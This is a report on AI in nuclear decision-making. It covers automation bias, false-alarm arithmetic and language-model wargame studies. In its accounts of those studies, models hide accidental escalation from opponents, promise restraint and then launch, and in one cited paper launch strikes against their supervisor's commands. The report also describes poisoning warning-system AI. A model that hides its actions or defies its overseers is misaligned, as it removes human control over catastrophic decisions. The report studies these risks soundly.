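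Deciding quickly also leaves leaders less time to reconsider. Singer points out that American officials proposed many of their most dangerous options in the first days of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and later dropped them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises a February 2026 roundtable at which a panellist similarly argued that diplomacy through human channels is slow and that the slowness can itself calm a crisis. Military AI programmes usually aim instead to decide faster than the enemy.

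### Undue trust in machine advice

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without examining it critically, is older than modern AI. Messmer (2025) recalls in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* that the American Patriot air-defence system shot down several friendly aircraft in 2003, even though human operators were part of the process. Stress and time pressure make the bias worse, and both would be severe during a nuclear alarm.

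*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes how a chatbot's error almost led American forces to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East during the war with Iran in spring 2026. An analyst had asked the chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and misidentified the material. The analyst used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, which stated that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and sent it out. Military aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked into the report and discovered that it came from a chatbot.

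The account comes from unnamed sources, one of whom said that the report "almost started a war". No one knows how China would have reacted to a boarding. The commanders trusted an ordinary-looking report, apparently without knowing that AI had helped write it. Training officers to be sceptical of AI would have done little good unless the report had been labelled as partly AI-written.

Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general, foresaw this problem in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. He warned that nuclear decision-makers might not realise AI was shaping their view of a crisis, and wanted analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning. Lin (2025), in *AI and Nuclear Weapons*, asks what keeping a human "in the loop" means if GPT drives every screen that informs the president.

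### Recommendations without reasons

Even an officer who wants to challenge a machine's output may be unable to trace how the machine reached it. Messmer contrasts systems that follow written rules, whose decisions anyone can trace and repeat, with neural networks, which learn patterns from data in ways that people find hard to reconstruct.

A warning program might report a 97 per cent chance of attack because two satellites independently detected rocket exhaust, or because of data from a single satellite and a pattern of military radio traffic that happened to precede attacks in the training simulations. An officer should take the first report very seriously and distrust the second, but the screen would show 97 per cent for both. A single score would also have hidden what made Stanislav Petrov doubt the alarm of 1983.

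An AI system's explanations would help only if users had time to read them, and SIPRI notes that users may fail to assess even a system whose logic they fully understand, because the data are too complex or the deadline too close. It also cites an experiment with fictional nuclear crises in which language models often chose more escalatory options than people did, and nobody could determine why.

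### Deliberate deception

An opponent can corrupt a warning system's training data so that it learns the wrong patterns, feed it false signals in operation, or break into its network to alter its output or shut it down. Shanahan adds that forged recordings of political or military leaders could distort the wider intelligence picture. According to Singer, Chinese forces have rehearsed for battles in which each side tries to deceive the other's AI with its own.

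A state might want to hide a real attack from a nuclear-armed rival, or make the rival's sensors so unreliable that it stops trusting them. It has little reason to fake a missile attack, but a third party might. Deception meant for a conventional battle could also affect nuclear warning if the same software analyses both. Shanahan fears cascades of this kind, in which a small error in one program feeds into another and grows.

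### When conventional and nuclear forces share systems

Wan worries about the entanglement of nuclear and conventional systems. American early-warning satellites detect both nuclear and conventional missiles. Crews of stealth bombers that can carry nuclear bombs also practise sinking ships with conventional ones. Russia's Iskander launcher can fire short-range missiles with either kind of warhead.

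Suppose a state at war uses AI to plan a cyberattack on one of its enemy's military satellites, aiming to disrupt conventional operations. The attack works, but the satellite was also part of the enemy's nuclear warning system. The enemy's leaders are now less able to detect a nuclear attack, and they know that blinding them would be a sensible first move in one. They may raise the alert level of their missiles, which the attacker's surveillance then detects. A nuclear crisis could start this way without any AI system malfunctioning or either government wanting one.

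AI mainly makes such attacks more tempting by making them look more likely to succeed. Better recognition software would not remove the ambiguity about warheads. A program might identify an Iskander launcher perfectly from a satellite picture, but the picture doesn't show whether the missile carries a nuclear or conventional warhead.

Governments have noticed that conventional attacks can reach nuclear forces. Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones against Russian bomber bases and an early-warning radar. Russia's revised 2024 nuclear doctrine explicitly included drones among the "aerospace attacks" that might justify a nuclear response. SIPRI believes that with such changes, a rival could more easily misjudge the threshold for nuclear use.

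### Correct information and poor decisions

Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that AI can be dangerous in a crisis even when its output is correct. They expect it to add to weaknesses that human judgement already has. One is psychic numbing, the failure of people's feelings to keep pace with the number of victims. Another is narrow attention. Saving one's own troops is vivid and urgent, while famine and the collapse of health care in the years after a nuclear war seem remote.

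*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports a survey experiment with nearly 3,000 American adults. Participants read about a ground war with Iran that the United States could win, and about a nuclear strike on a city that would end the war sooner and spare American troops. In the group told that the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, 31.6 per cent preferred it to continuing the ground war. In the group told that it would kill 2 million, 27.6 per cent still preferred it, only four percentage points fewer.

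The participants later saw both strikes side by side. Support for killing 2 million people fell to 5.1 per cent, but support for using one of the two nuclear options rose to 40 per cent because the larger strike made the smaller one look moderate.

The casualty figures did not mislead anyone, so more accurate figures would not have corrected the answers. The result matters for software that recommends courses of action, because the list of options can change the choice even if every entry is accurate. A program that added an extreme strike for completeness might make a smaller nuclear strike more attractive. Speed and volume would make the problem worse. Slovic and Lin describe an exercise in which AI correctly detects mobile missile launchers moving, and a worried official has to decide what the movement means.

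The experiment did not include AI, and the participants were members of the public who had no advisers and bore no responsibility. It shows that ordinary people have this weakness. The claim that AI would amplify it in a president is an inference, though leaders are presumably not immune to numbing.

### How far to believe an alarm

How much an alarm proves depends on the sensor and on how likely an attack was beforehand. Let *p* be the chance of an attack in a given period, *d* the chance that the system detects a real attack and *f* the chance that it raises an alarm when there is none. The chance that an alarm is right is

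P(attack | alarm) = p × d / [p × d + (1 − p) × f]

In a hypothetical case, the chance of an attack in any given period is 1 in 10,000. The warning system detects practically every attack and raises a false alarm in 1 of every 1,000 periods without one. Over 10 million periods, there would be 1,000 attacks, practically all detected, and 9,999 false alarms. Only about 9 per cent of alarms would be real, so a system that is "99.9 per cent accurate" in peacetime would still raise about ten false alarms for every real one.

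If AI cut the false-alarm rate to 1 in 100,000, there would be only about 100 false alarms. That would be a great improvement, but about one alarm in eleven would still be false.

| Chance of attack beforehand | False-alarm rate | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 9% |

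A leader who believes war is close and puts the chance of attack at 1 in 100 should believe a warning from the poorer system as readily as a calm leader believes one from the better system. This is reasonable if the fear is justified, but if the fear comes from faulty intelligence, it makes a false alarm look convincing. An AI system that exaggerates a rival's hostility can therefore do damage even if a different program with an excellent record handles the warning.

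A separate sensor helps a great deal. In the earlier example, an alarm is right 9 per cent of the time, with 1,000 real attacks for every 9,999 false alarms. If a radar would confirm 99 per cent of real attacks but shows nothing once the warheads should be in view, only 10 of the real attacks remain possible, against almost all of the false alarms. The chance of an attack drops to about 0.1 per cent. But if one program processes the data from both sensors and the same flaw affects both results, their agreement may add no evidence.

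### Why nobody knows the real rates

Engineers can measure how well satellites detect rocket launches, because countries regularly test missiles and launch spacecraft. But no country has ever launched nuclear missiles at another, so there are no real attacks on which to measure how well a system recognises one. Developers have to train and test it on simulations, which include guesses about weapons and plans that the enemy keeps secret, so a high score may mean only that the system has learned those guesses.

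False alarms do occur, but establishing a very low rate by counting them takes an impractical amount of evidence. To be 95 per cent confident that a rate is below 1 in 100,000, one needs about 300,000 independent trials without a false alarm, which takes more than 800 years if each day counts as one trial. Counting each minute as a trial would not add much evidence, since neighbouring minutes are alike and a reflection that causes a false reading may last for many of them.

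Even a perfect peacetime record might not predict how a system performs in a crisis, when forces move, communications change and an enemy may be trying to deceive the sensors. The record might also no longer apply after a major software update. Testing the equipment cannot show how likely an attack was before the alarm sounded, which is a matter of political judgement.

### The case for using AI

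The same arithmetic supports careful use of AI, because lower false-alarm rates matter so much. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes several ways AI could reduce false alarms. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that used an object's speed, shape and altitude to discard false missile tracks. Other programs could compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of past ones or look for readings that suggest a broken sensor. Technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms, so a fault detector would be useful, though it might not have helped in 1983, when the satellite was working and detected real light.

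AI could also give leaders more time to think. Suppose they have 20 minutes and their staff need 12 to check an alarm. If software cut the checking to 4 minutes, leaders would have 16 minutes to think instead of 8. Messmer considers this one of the most promising uses. It helps only if governments use the extra time for thinking. That time could be lost if a rival used similar technology to shorten its attack, or if commanders revised their plans so that the decision came sooner.

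Singer's more basic objection is that leaders have almost no reason to let a machine decide on nuclear war or to follow its advice against their own judgement. Elected politicians are confident in themselves and would face public outrage, and authoritarian rulers are even less willing to share power. Nuclear planning also does not need AI the way conventional war does, because most nuclear targets are large and chosen in advance, while conventional forces chase thousands of moving targets.

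This is a strong argument against scenarios in which governments casually hand over the launch decision, although a state that feared losing its leaders in a first strike might find some use for automatic retaliation. The argument is weaker against scenarios in which AI gives bad advice, because a president who would never obey a machine might still act on their own judgement, shaped by machine-written reports. Singer accepts much of this and counts misperception and lost time among the real dangers.

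### What is known in 2026

Public evidence about AI in nuclear systems is patchy, and experts describe it differently. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) or formal decision procedures. Five months later, the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable assumed that AI was already in parts of NC3. Some of the disagreement is probably about definitions. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and many more feed information into them. One expert may count a program that predicts when a radar needs repair as AI in NC3, while another may consider it ordinary maintenance.

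In the **United States**, the early-warning system is partly automated, and people interpret its results. General Anthony Cotton, then head of the command responsible for nuclear forces, told Congress in March 2025 that it would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making", with a human in the loop for all critical actions. *On the Precipice* (Hays 2026) reads this as a sign of growing momentum towards using AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). But according to *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp 2026), nuclear uses had lower priority in June 2026 than planning, intelligence analysis and office work, although the Pentagon was bringing AI into NC3 cybersecurity.

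The clearest changes are in systems peripheral to nuclear decisions. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for technology to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find links that analysts might miss. That month Isabelle Williams wrote in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* that AI was beginning to enter parts of the nuclear enterprise while governments had a limited understanding of the risks. These developments make SIPRI's indirect route look more relevant than the film's, but they don't establish that AI advises an American president on nuclear use.

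The most concrete public example for **Russia** is Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that will reportedly operate autonomously once deployed. Its autonomy concerns how the drone travels, so it is weak evidence about who would order an attack or whether AI helps Russian officers judge a warning. The Institute for Security and Technology's scenario in which Russia adopts AI recklessly was invented for a workshop and isn't evidence of what Russia has done.

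**China** is investing heavily in AI for conventional war, including networks that combine data from land, sea, air, space and cyberspace to find targets. Singer cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the Chinese military published, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. This is evidence against a large open programme, but a military would probably keep its most sensitive nuclear projects out of public tenders. In November 2024 China agreed with the United States that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but the agreement does not cover the use of AI for warning and advice. Singer writes that only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can authorise a launch, whereas SIPRI thinks a collective body may have to approve it. If so, several people rather than one would have to accept an AI's mistaken advice before it could lead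 to a launch.

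## Language models playing national leaders

Large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to answer questions from large amounts of text. In a crisis, a staff officer could ask one what a rival is likely to do next, or which options to put before the president. To find out how a model might answer, researchers have had language models play or advise national leaders in invented crises. The models used nuclear weapons readily in some of these experiments and hardly ever in others. Much of the difference comes from how the researchers designed the tests.

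### The first experiments

*Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) simulated a world of eight nations, all run by the same language model. The study tested five models this way, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama-2. On each turn a nation could send messages and take up to three actions, which ranged from trade agreements to cyberattacks and nuclear strikes. Another language model then described the consequences. All five models escalated, in ways the researchers found hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones. The worry was therefore about rare outbursts of aggression.

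In the same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues gave language models and national-security experts the same US-China crisis scenario, which had no nuclear options. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports that the models were more aggressive than the experts and that their choices depended heavily on how the researchers described the scenario.

### Payne's tournament

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, thought these early tests were too short or too simple to show how leaders build reputations, bluff and learn. In February 2026 he published the results of a longer contest between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played each rival six times and a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two fictional states resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had 1,944 nuclear warheads, while the other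 had 347 but a much larger army.

Both sides moved at the same time. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal of its intentions and an action. The two did not have to match, so a model could promise restraint while attacking. There were 30 possible actions, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. The program assigned each action a number between −95 and 1,000 for scoring, but the models saw only verbal descriptions of the actions.

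Payne added random accidents to imitate the confusion of war. Whenever a side did anything at the nuclear level, even announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons, the program had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing that action with another up to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident knew about it.

| Model | Games with an action at or above "limited nuclear use" | Games with a threat against cities or worse | Games with all-out nuclear war |
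|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Eight of the 30 options were conciliatory, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender. No model chose any of them, even when losing. The mildest choice any model made was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which accounted for about 7 per cent of actions.

Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour more than that of the other models. Nine games had no deadline apart from a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, when the side with more territory would win, though eleven of them ended in an outright win by then. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 reached the level of limited nuclear use in 17 per cent of its games and lost all four that it played against other models. With a deadline, it reached that level every time and won six games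 out of eight. Its earlier restraint had led its opponents to predict more restraint. On the last turn of one game, Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would keep to conventional forces, but GPT-5.2 then launched a nuclear attack.

All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, in a scenario with intelligence reports of an imminent, massive nuclear strike by the enemy. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a less severe action and the accident rule raised it to all-out war. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning before a strategic strike in one case and several tactical strikes (attacks with smaller weapons on military targets) in the other, which it described as "controlled".

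Payne's program notified a model when its own escalation was accidental and prompted it to consider saying so. In a result that received less attention, no model ever told its opponent, and the opponents treated the accidents as deliberate aggression. Governments set up hotlines for this situation, but a hotline would not help if the side that had the accident chose not to disclose it.

### Rules that rewarded escalation

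After each turn, the side that had taken the higher action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions. A lead of five points won the game outright. Fighting wore down both armies, but civilian deaths did not count towards victory or defeat. A conciliatory action lost territory against almost any action by the opponent. The models could not see the numbers, but they saw territory change hands after every turn and could work out which actions gained it. Their refusal to make concessions may therefore reflect the scoring as much as any preference for conflict.

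The scenarios also encouraged escalation. One included a warning that "failure to act preemptively means certain destruction" and a statement that success required nuclear action. In another, backing down would cost the leader several allies. Payne replies that the same instructions produced three very different styles of play, and that each model kept its style whichever state it led. This is good evidence that the models differ, but much weaker evidence of how often they would use nuclear weapons under other instructions, because wording that made all three more aggressive would still leave them different from one another.

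A blog post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects to the accident rule. Accidents could make an action more escalatory but never less, and Payne's totals count the escalated actions as the models' own. An average game contained roughly 13 actions at the nuclear level, so if each had a 10 per cent chance of an accident, about 75 per cent of games would have at least one (1 − 0.9¹³). Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games, with 46 in all. Payne is also inconsistent about the accidents' effect. Some footnotes list all-out war as GPT-5.2's choice, while the main text explains that the program had escalated the model's action to that level.

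Another weakness is the small sample of 21 games, which Payne accepts is too few to be confident about every finding. Each model took part 14 times, counting both sides when it played itself, so the gap between Claude's 86 per cent and GPT-5.2's 64 per cent amounts to three games. No people played, so nobody knows whether human leaders would have shown more restraint under the same rules.

Another study gives some support to the effect of deadlines. In Payne's games, the scenarios with deadlines also involved different crises, some with the survival of the state at stake, and Payne concedes that the effects of the deadline and the crisis can't be fully separated. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) describes a cleaner test, in which four models played 320 games of a simpler conflict. In the basic version, 65 per cent of games ended in war. When the players were told that the game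 would last exactly ten rounds, every game did. This matches a familiar result in game theory. Players have reason to cooperate partly because the other side can punish a betrayal later, which it can't do after the last round.

In the same experiment, letting the players communicate reduced the share of games that ended in war to 42.5 per cent, and adding more players raised it to 81.3 per cent. GPT-5 was the most warlike of the four models, though it is closely related to the model that was too passive to win Payne's open-ended games.

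### Where the 95 per cent figure comes from

Most people who heard of Payne's study heard one number, the share of simulated crises in which the models used nuclear weapons. Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises* reported that the models had "launched nuclear strikes" in 95 per cent of the scenarios. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* gave the count as 20 games out of 21.

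In the main results, both sides engaged in nuclear signalling in 95 per cent of games, for example by announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons or by moving them forward. Payne stresses that actual use was less common. The headline of King's College London's statement, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), also uses the figure for signalling. But later in the paper Payne writes that 95 per cent of games saw tactical nuclear use, which is the claim journalists reported, and the university's statement quotes that sentence too.

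Payne's count of "tactical use" is too broad. It covers every action numbered 450 or higher, including two that are only threats. At 850 a state targets major cities and demands surrender, and at 950 it prepares a strategic strike and gives a last warning. Neither description includes a detonation. The count also includes actions that reached 450 only because of an accident.

The 95 per cent is therefore the share of games in which both sides signalled, and also the share in which at least one side reached 450 on the scale. Payne does not give the share in which a model chose to launch a nuclear strike. It was probably still high, because Payne mentions only three cases of a state threatening a strategic strike before anyone had crossed the nuclear threshold.

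A second figure was similarly misreported. Payne wrote in *Shall we play a game?* (2026), an essay about the study, that opponents de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time after a model used tactical nuclear weapons, and Axios repeated this in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). In the paper, the 25 per cent refers to all actions at the nuclear level, including mere announcements. For actions numbered 450 or higher, the paper gives 18 per cent in one place and 14 per cent in another. These lower figures strengthen Payne's point that nuclear escalation seldom made an opponent back down.

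### The same question five times

In August 2026, researchers from the think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI published *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a fixed set of questions for comparing AI models on nuclear policy. It uses 151 short scenarios written by two specialists in international relations. About half concern escalation in a crisis, and the others are about building nuclear weapons, stopping other states from building them, and joining arms-control agreements. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing the country that the model was advising and adding sentences that raised the pressure. They put each prompt to eight American and Chinese models five times, with the options in random order, and collected about 380,000 answers.

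In the escalation scenarios, a model had to choose between not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening to use nuclear weapons and using them. The share of answers that were nuclear threats or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these were threats. Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose it.

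The models often gave different answers to the same prompt. All five answers were the same for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, and for 24 per cent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. These mixed prompts produced 78 per cent of the nuclear answers from DeepSeek, which looked like one of the more hawkish models. The most consistent model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also chose nuclear use most often, though only 1.9 per cent of the time.

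In otherwise identical scenarios, the models chose a nuclear option in an average of 31 per cent of answers for North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and 10 per cent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this difference bias, because real states have different nuclear policies and good advice might reflect them. In a sample of answers that they read closely, a quarter of those advising China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. But a model may also be repeating what English-language writers tend to say about North Korea, and the benchmark can't distinguish between these explanations.

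Language that added pressure had less effect. The researchers added one sentence saying that the state's survival was in danger and another raising a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. Together these increased the share of nuclear answers by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 points each for GPT-5.2 and GLM, with no clear effect on the other five models. GPT-5.2 had changed far more in Payne's deadline games. This suggests that alarming language alone does not explain that change, and that much of it came from having no further turns in which to recover.

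Claude was among the least forceful models in the escalation scenarios, yet it refused to cooperate with arms control more often than five of the other seven models. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of prompts, models chose it in 14 of 24 arms-control answers, each time proposing conditional cooperation. Some of the apparent refusals may therefore have occurred because the original prompts did not offer that option. Models chose "None of the above" less often in the escalation scenarios, in 19 per cent of answers.

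### Why the two kinds of rate don't compare

Payne's models reached the level of nuclear use in 64 to 86 per cent of their games, while the benchmark's models chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of their answers. These results do not necessarily conflict, because a game contains many decisions and one at that level is enough for the whole game to count.

If *p* is the chance that any single decision is nuclear, and a game has *n* independent decisions, then

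P(at least one nuclear decision in the game) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions, counting both sides. If each decision independently had a 10 per cent chance of being nuclear, about 96 per cent of games would include at least one nuclear decision. With a 2 per cent chance, 47 per cent of games would. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* points out that actions numbered 450 or higher made up at most 11 per cent of any model's actions. The same play can therefore be described as "nuclear in 95 per cent of games" or "non-nuclear in about nine moves out of ten".

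However, the formula can't convert one study's rate into the other's, because decisions in a game are not independent. One nuclear strike makes another more likely. The benchmark's scenarios end after a single answer, so no opponent can retaliate. The benchmark also counts any nuclear threat as a nuclear option, while Payne's count of "tactical use" leaves out the milder threats. A fair comparison would need to test the same models on the same crises, both with single answers and in full games.

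### Reasoning in Japanese

Nearly all these experiments were in English. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested nine models in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese. Each model advised a nuclear-armed state on the last turn of a contest with a state that had no nuclear weapons. A launch would win immediately, and the victim could not retaliate. The prompt contained nothing about civilians or morality. Touchent varied how badly the state needed the strike by making it behind, level or already ahead in the contest.

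| Position of the state | Claude Sonnet 4.6, English | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Japanese | Gemini 3.1 Pro, English | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losing | 97% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Level | 93% | 17% | 100% | 100% |
| Winning | 40% | 0% | 53% | 13% |

Each figure is the share of 30 runs in which the model recommended a launch. Five other models, including GPT-5.2, usually recommended a launch regardless of language, even when they were winning. Using languages other than English did not reliably make models more cautious. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended a launch from a winning position in every French and Portuguese run, more often than in English.

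Touchent then varied the language of the prompt and the language of the model's reasoning separately. When Claude Sonnet was given an English prompt that put it in a winning position and had to reason in English, it launched in 93 per cent of runs. When it had to reason in Japanese from the same prompt, it launched in 37 per cent. With a Japanese prompt and English reasoning, it launched in 80 per cent, so the language of reasoning had a much larger effect than the language of the prompt. Touchent suggests that this is because Japanese writing about nuclear weapons focuses more on their victims, and the Japanese answers did mention moral consequences that the prompt had left out. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it on the training data.

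In the test's main experiment, Claude Sonnet launched from a winning position in 40 per cent of English runs. Telling it to do all its analysis in English, the language it was already reading, raised this to 93 per cent. This seemingly routine instruction had a larger effect than any change meant to heighten the danger, which may matter to anyone planning to use such a model.

### A war over Taiwan

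Leo Keay, who studies American nuclear strategy, built simulations closer to real military planning, including one of a war between the United States and China over Taiwan in 2030. Keay explains in *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, that the model received military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from earlier wargames. It had to weigh escalation against restraint explicitly, and Keay repeated the process hundreds of times under varying conditions.

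Simulated states tended to use nuclear weapons when they were about to lose the conventional war, well before their survival was in doubt. They usually limited the strikes and aimed them at military targets, and the most common endings were stalemates, pauses or bargaining amid severe damage. Keay found the same threshold in exercises with human players. The model had already been exposed to insights from wargames and may have been repeating them, which makes this agreement weaker evidence. Keay's article gives no rates, so it supports the claim that escalation often stops short of all-out war but not any estimate of how often.

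Payne's results, like Keay's, show a separate and much higher threshold for all-out nuclear war than for limited nuclear use. Human leaders since 1945 have avoided any use of nuclear weapons, while the models seem to stop only at the destruction of cities. Once two states have begun to exchange small nuclear weapons, an accident or a misreading could still escalate the conflict to all-out war, as the accident rule did with GPT-5.2.

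### From a game to advice for a president

GPT-5.2 took part in three of these experiments, and its record shows how much depends on the design.

| Test | What GPT-5.2 did |
|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Reached the level of limited nuclear use in 17% of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | Reached that level in every game |
| Jensen and colleagues | Chose nuclear use in less than 2% of answers |
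| Touchent | Launched in 93–100% of runs |

Each of these rates depends on the rules, the prompt and the options on offer as well as on the model, so none is the model's true rate of nuclear use. In Touchent's game, a launch carried no risk and guaranteed victory, and the model was told that its leaders expected to win. In the benchmark, nothing depended on the model's answer.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that researchers can learn a good deal about language models from such games but very little about human leaders. Wargames are useful because human players draw on their experience and fears and can explain afterwards why they acted as they did. Panda and Reddie are not surprised that the models escalate. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to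 use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it. The doubts that officials express in private rarely reach the training data. Payne offers another explanation, that models lack the fear that restrained leaders in 1962. The experiments don't settle which explanation is right, and both may be.

As Payne puts it, "No one's handing nuclear codes to ChatGPT." The results matter because officers might use a language model to prepare assessments and options, as armed forces have begun to do with commercial models in conventional war. For that use, the relevant finding is that the answers vary from run to run. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of five, an officer who asks once has a 20 per cent chance of seeing that recommendation, but one who asks five times has a 67 per cent chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.8⁵) and can pass on whichever answer suits the argument.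 People tend to trust machine advice, which would make this worse because the president would see one confident paragraph and none of the other answers.

Threats deserve more attention than they have had. The benchmark's models almost never recommended nuclear use, but some recommended a nuclear threat in about one answer in five. Jensen and colleagues worry that software that suggests such threats so readily could make them seem normal. Payne's games add another reason for concern, because the opponent backed down on the next turn after only 27 per cent of the models' 285 explicit conditional threats ("if you do this, we will do that").

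Some uses avoid most of these problems because the model doesn't have to behave like a national leader, though a person still has to judge the results. Panda and Reddie suggest that language models could write scenarios for wargames, help human players think through an opponent's likely responses, and search hundreds of pages of notes for patterns. Keay wants the models to explore many possible paths of escalation so that planners can question their assumptions.

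The experiments cover models released up to early 2026, which newer ones have since replaced. Touchent's comparison shows no simple trend that would predict how later models behave. Claude Opus 4.6, among the newest models in that test, never recommended a launch in English when its side was level or winning, but did so in 90 per cent of runs when it was losing. Results for one version cannot be assumed to hold for the next. Jensen and colleagues also note that a military system would need separate tests, because it would have its own instructions, documents and tools, any of which could change the answers.

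Another country would find such tests even harder to carry out. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes simulations in which models launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's commands, and better reasoning did not prevent this. It also presents a hypothetical case in which two states sign an arms-control agreement while each relies on its own model for advice. Inspectors can count missiles, but they currently have no method for verifying whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation.

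## Threatening automatic nuclear retaliation

In the experiments with language models, a machine played or advised a leader. A government could also let a machine decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. It might do this deliberately, because a threat is more frightening when nobody can call it off, though the usual fear is that it would happen through carelessness.

### Why a leader might want less control

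Suppose Russia invades a small NATO country and threatens to use nuclear weapons if the alliance intervenes. If NATO intervened anyway, Russia's leader would do better not to carry out the threat, because a nuclear attack would risk devastating retaliation. NATO can work this out in advance and may ignore the threat. A threat to retaliate after a nuclear attack has a similar weakness, because firing back would not save cities already destroyed.

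Strategists compare such a crisis to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. Thomas Schelling, a theorist of nuclear bargaining, wrote of a "threat that leaves something to chance", in which a leader deliberately raises the risk of war and leaves the rival to end the danger by giving in.

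Leaders can commit themselves to carrying out a nuclear threat by putting missiles on high alert, letting junior officers fire them, or making public threats that would be embarrassing to withdraw. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) point out in *Delegating Destruction* that in each case somebody still has to decide to launch, and that person may refuse. The fact that a launch would be suicidal does not stop a computer unless its programmers make it take that into account. Automation therefore commits a leader more firmly.

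Automating retaliation makes the threat more credible by removing people who might hesitate to carry it out, but it also makes accidents more likely. Those same people might doubt that an attack is real, as Stanislav Petrov did in 1983, and it is hard to remove their reluctance to retaliate without also removing that doubt. If both sides automate, neither can back down in a crisis.

A state can threaten automatic retaliation without AI. A fixed rule to fire after a nuclear explosion commits the state more firmly than a program that first calculates the consequences, because the program might not fire if it calculated that firing was pointless. AI matters more when the trigger is an event that is harder to recognise than a nuclear explosion, such as the take-off of an enemy's strike aircraft.

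### The Soviet Perimeter system

The Soviet Union came closest to building such a machine. Engineers designed Perimeter, also called Dead Hand, to ensure retaliation even if an American strike killed the country's leaders. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, described how it worked, drawing on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it and on American officials who confirmed key details:

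1. In a crisis, the General Staff, the highest military body, sends a radio station near Moscow part of the codes that unlock the missiles. The station can then act without further orders.
2. Equipment at the station checks whether it has lost contact with the General Staff and whether nuclear weapons have exploded nearby.
3. If both have happened, it transmits a launch order to special command rockets up to 600 miles (about 970 km) away.
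4. The command rockets take off and fly over the missile fields for about 30 minutes, broadcasting signals that fire the nuclear missiles without any action by local crews.

The command rockets are the best-documented part. On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles launched 40 minutes apart. According to Blair, the first was a command rocket that relayed a launch order to the second, a long-range missile in Kazakhstan. This is good evidence that a rocket could relay an order, but not that sensors could have produced the order on their own.

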